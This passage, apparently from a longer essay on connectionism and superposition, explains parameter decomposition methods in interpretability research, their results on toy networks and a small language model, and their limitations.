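In 2025, interpretability researchers began to search for something close to these shares with a family of methods called parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. The aim is to write a trained network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

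Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by dividing each weight matrix into outer products:

$$W \approx u_1v_1^{\top} + u_2v_2^{\top} + \dots + u_Cv_C^{\top}.$$

The matrix with two associations already had this form, with one outer product for each association. In a trained network, the outer products are unknown, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

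For each input, a small additional network rates how much each component matters with a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The procedure then multiplies each component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A component with a $g_c$ of 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, alone or with others, without changing the output. A further penalty on high values of $g_c$ prevents the method from marking every component as important.

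Testing the removal of components in any combination matters because a decomposition can add up to the original weights and still be wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a spurious decomposition with one invented component for every training input. Each component gives the right output for its own input, and a leftover component makes the total match the original weights. This amounts to a lookup table and explains nothing about the network. The removal test excludes it because, when only some of the invented components are removed, those that remain would interfere with one another.

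Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried their method on one of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which represents five features in two dimensions. The method found five significant components, which matched the five columns of the weight matrix almost exactly. Each column contains the weights for a single feature, so the components share no weights. If each connection counts as a part, the matrix has no superposition in van Gelder's sense, even though the activations have feature superposition.

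A second toy network had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 hidden units. The method split the hidden layer's input weights into 100 components, one for each function, and each component used many hidden units. Because the inputs lay along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, nearly every weight should contain shares for many functions, as the stronger reading requires.

In the weights out of the same hidden layer, the method instead found 50 components that always seemed to work together as a single mechanism serving every function. The earlier method had divided these weights into about 100 components, one per function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attributed that division to a badly chosen setting. The shares that researchers find can therefore depend on the method. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) also questions whether this toy network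 is a good example.

### A small language model

The 2026 study applied a stronger version of the method to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. This version removed components at random and also searched for the combinations whose removal did the most damage. The decomposition had 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position in a text.

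Many components had recognisable roles, such as detecting opening brackets or helping to predict closing ones. When the model was about to close an angled bracket, it gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two important components reduced this to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on which was removed. Removing both reduced it to 0.046, and other closing symbols then became more probable. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which describes a more scalable method, reports a component that signals a repeated name and another connected with "John".

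The reconstruction was imperfect. The original model's prediction error was 2.71, compared with 2.72 using all the components and 2.94 using only the important ones. The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Searches for damaging combinations also found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that complete resistance to such searches may be too much to ask, because apparently inactive parts of a network are slightly involved. The causal-difference objection therefore arises again as a matter of degree, since someone has to decide how small an effect can be before a weight no longer counts as taking part.

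Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model. One component responded to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and changing its output direction made the model predict the "o" of a surprised face instead. This resembles changing a single memory, although the component encodes a tendency to make a certain prediction, not a proposition. Fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers said they had deliberately chosen a favourable case.

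*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) provides a closer comparison with "Dogs have fur". It tested GPT-2 on two factual sentences, including one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball. According to the paper, when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, unused components can acquire new computations during the analysis. A component that seems to store one fact could therefore be partly a product of the method.

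The method can also miss mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when either of two mechanisms would be enough to produce the same effect, the pressure to use few components may leave one out. It reports preliminary evidence of this in a decomposition for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a more basic doubt about whether the mechanisms in a network combine by adding their weights at all.

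It would be useful to decompose Ramsey and colleagues' Networks A and B, with randomised weights as a control, as for dictionary learning. A separate component for each proposition, in weights that other propositions also use, would support the stronger reading. Such components would also be the hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would damage their argument. But the components might instead represent general rules, such as that cats and dogs have the same body parts. That would explain why Network A classed "Cats have legs" as true, but some propositions, like the price of cocoa, would then have no share of their own.

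If the method failed to separate the propositions, they might still have shares that are not a few simple, additive components. But if better methods reproduced the networks accurately and still failed to separate the propositions, Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion would become more plausible. The weights would then be superposed only in the weak sense that also applies to random weights.
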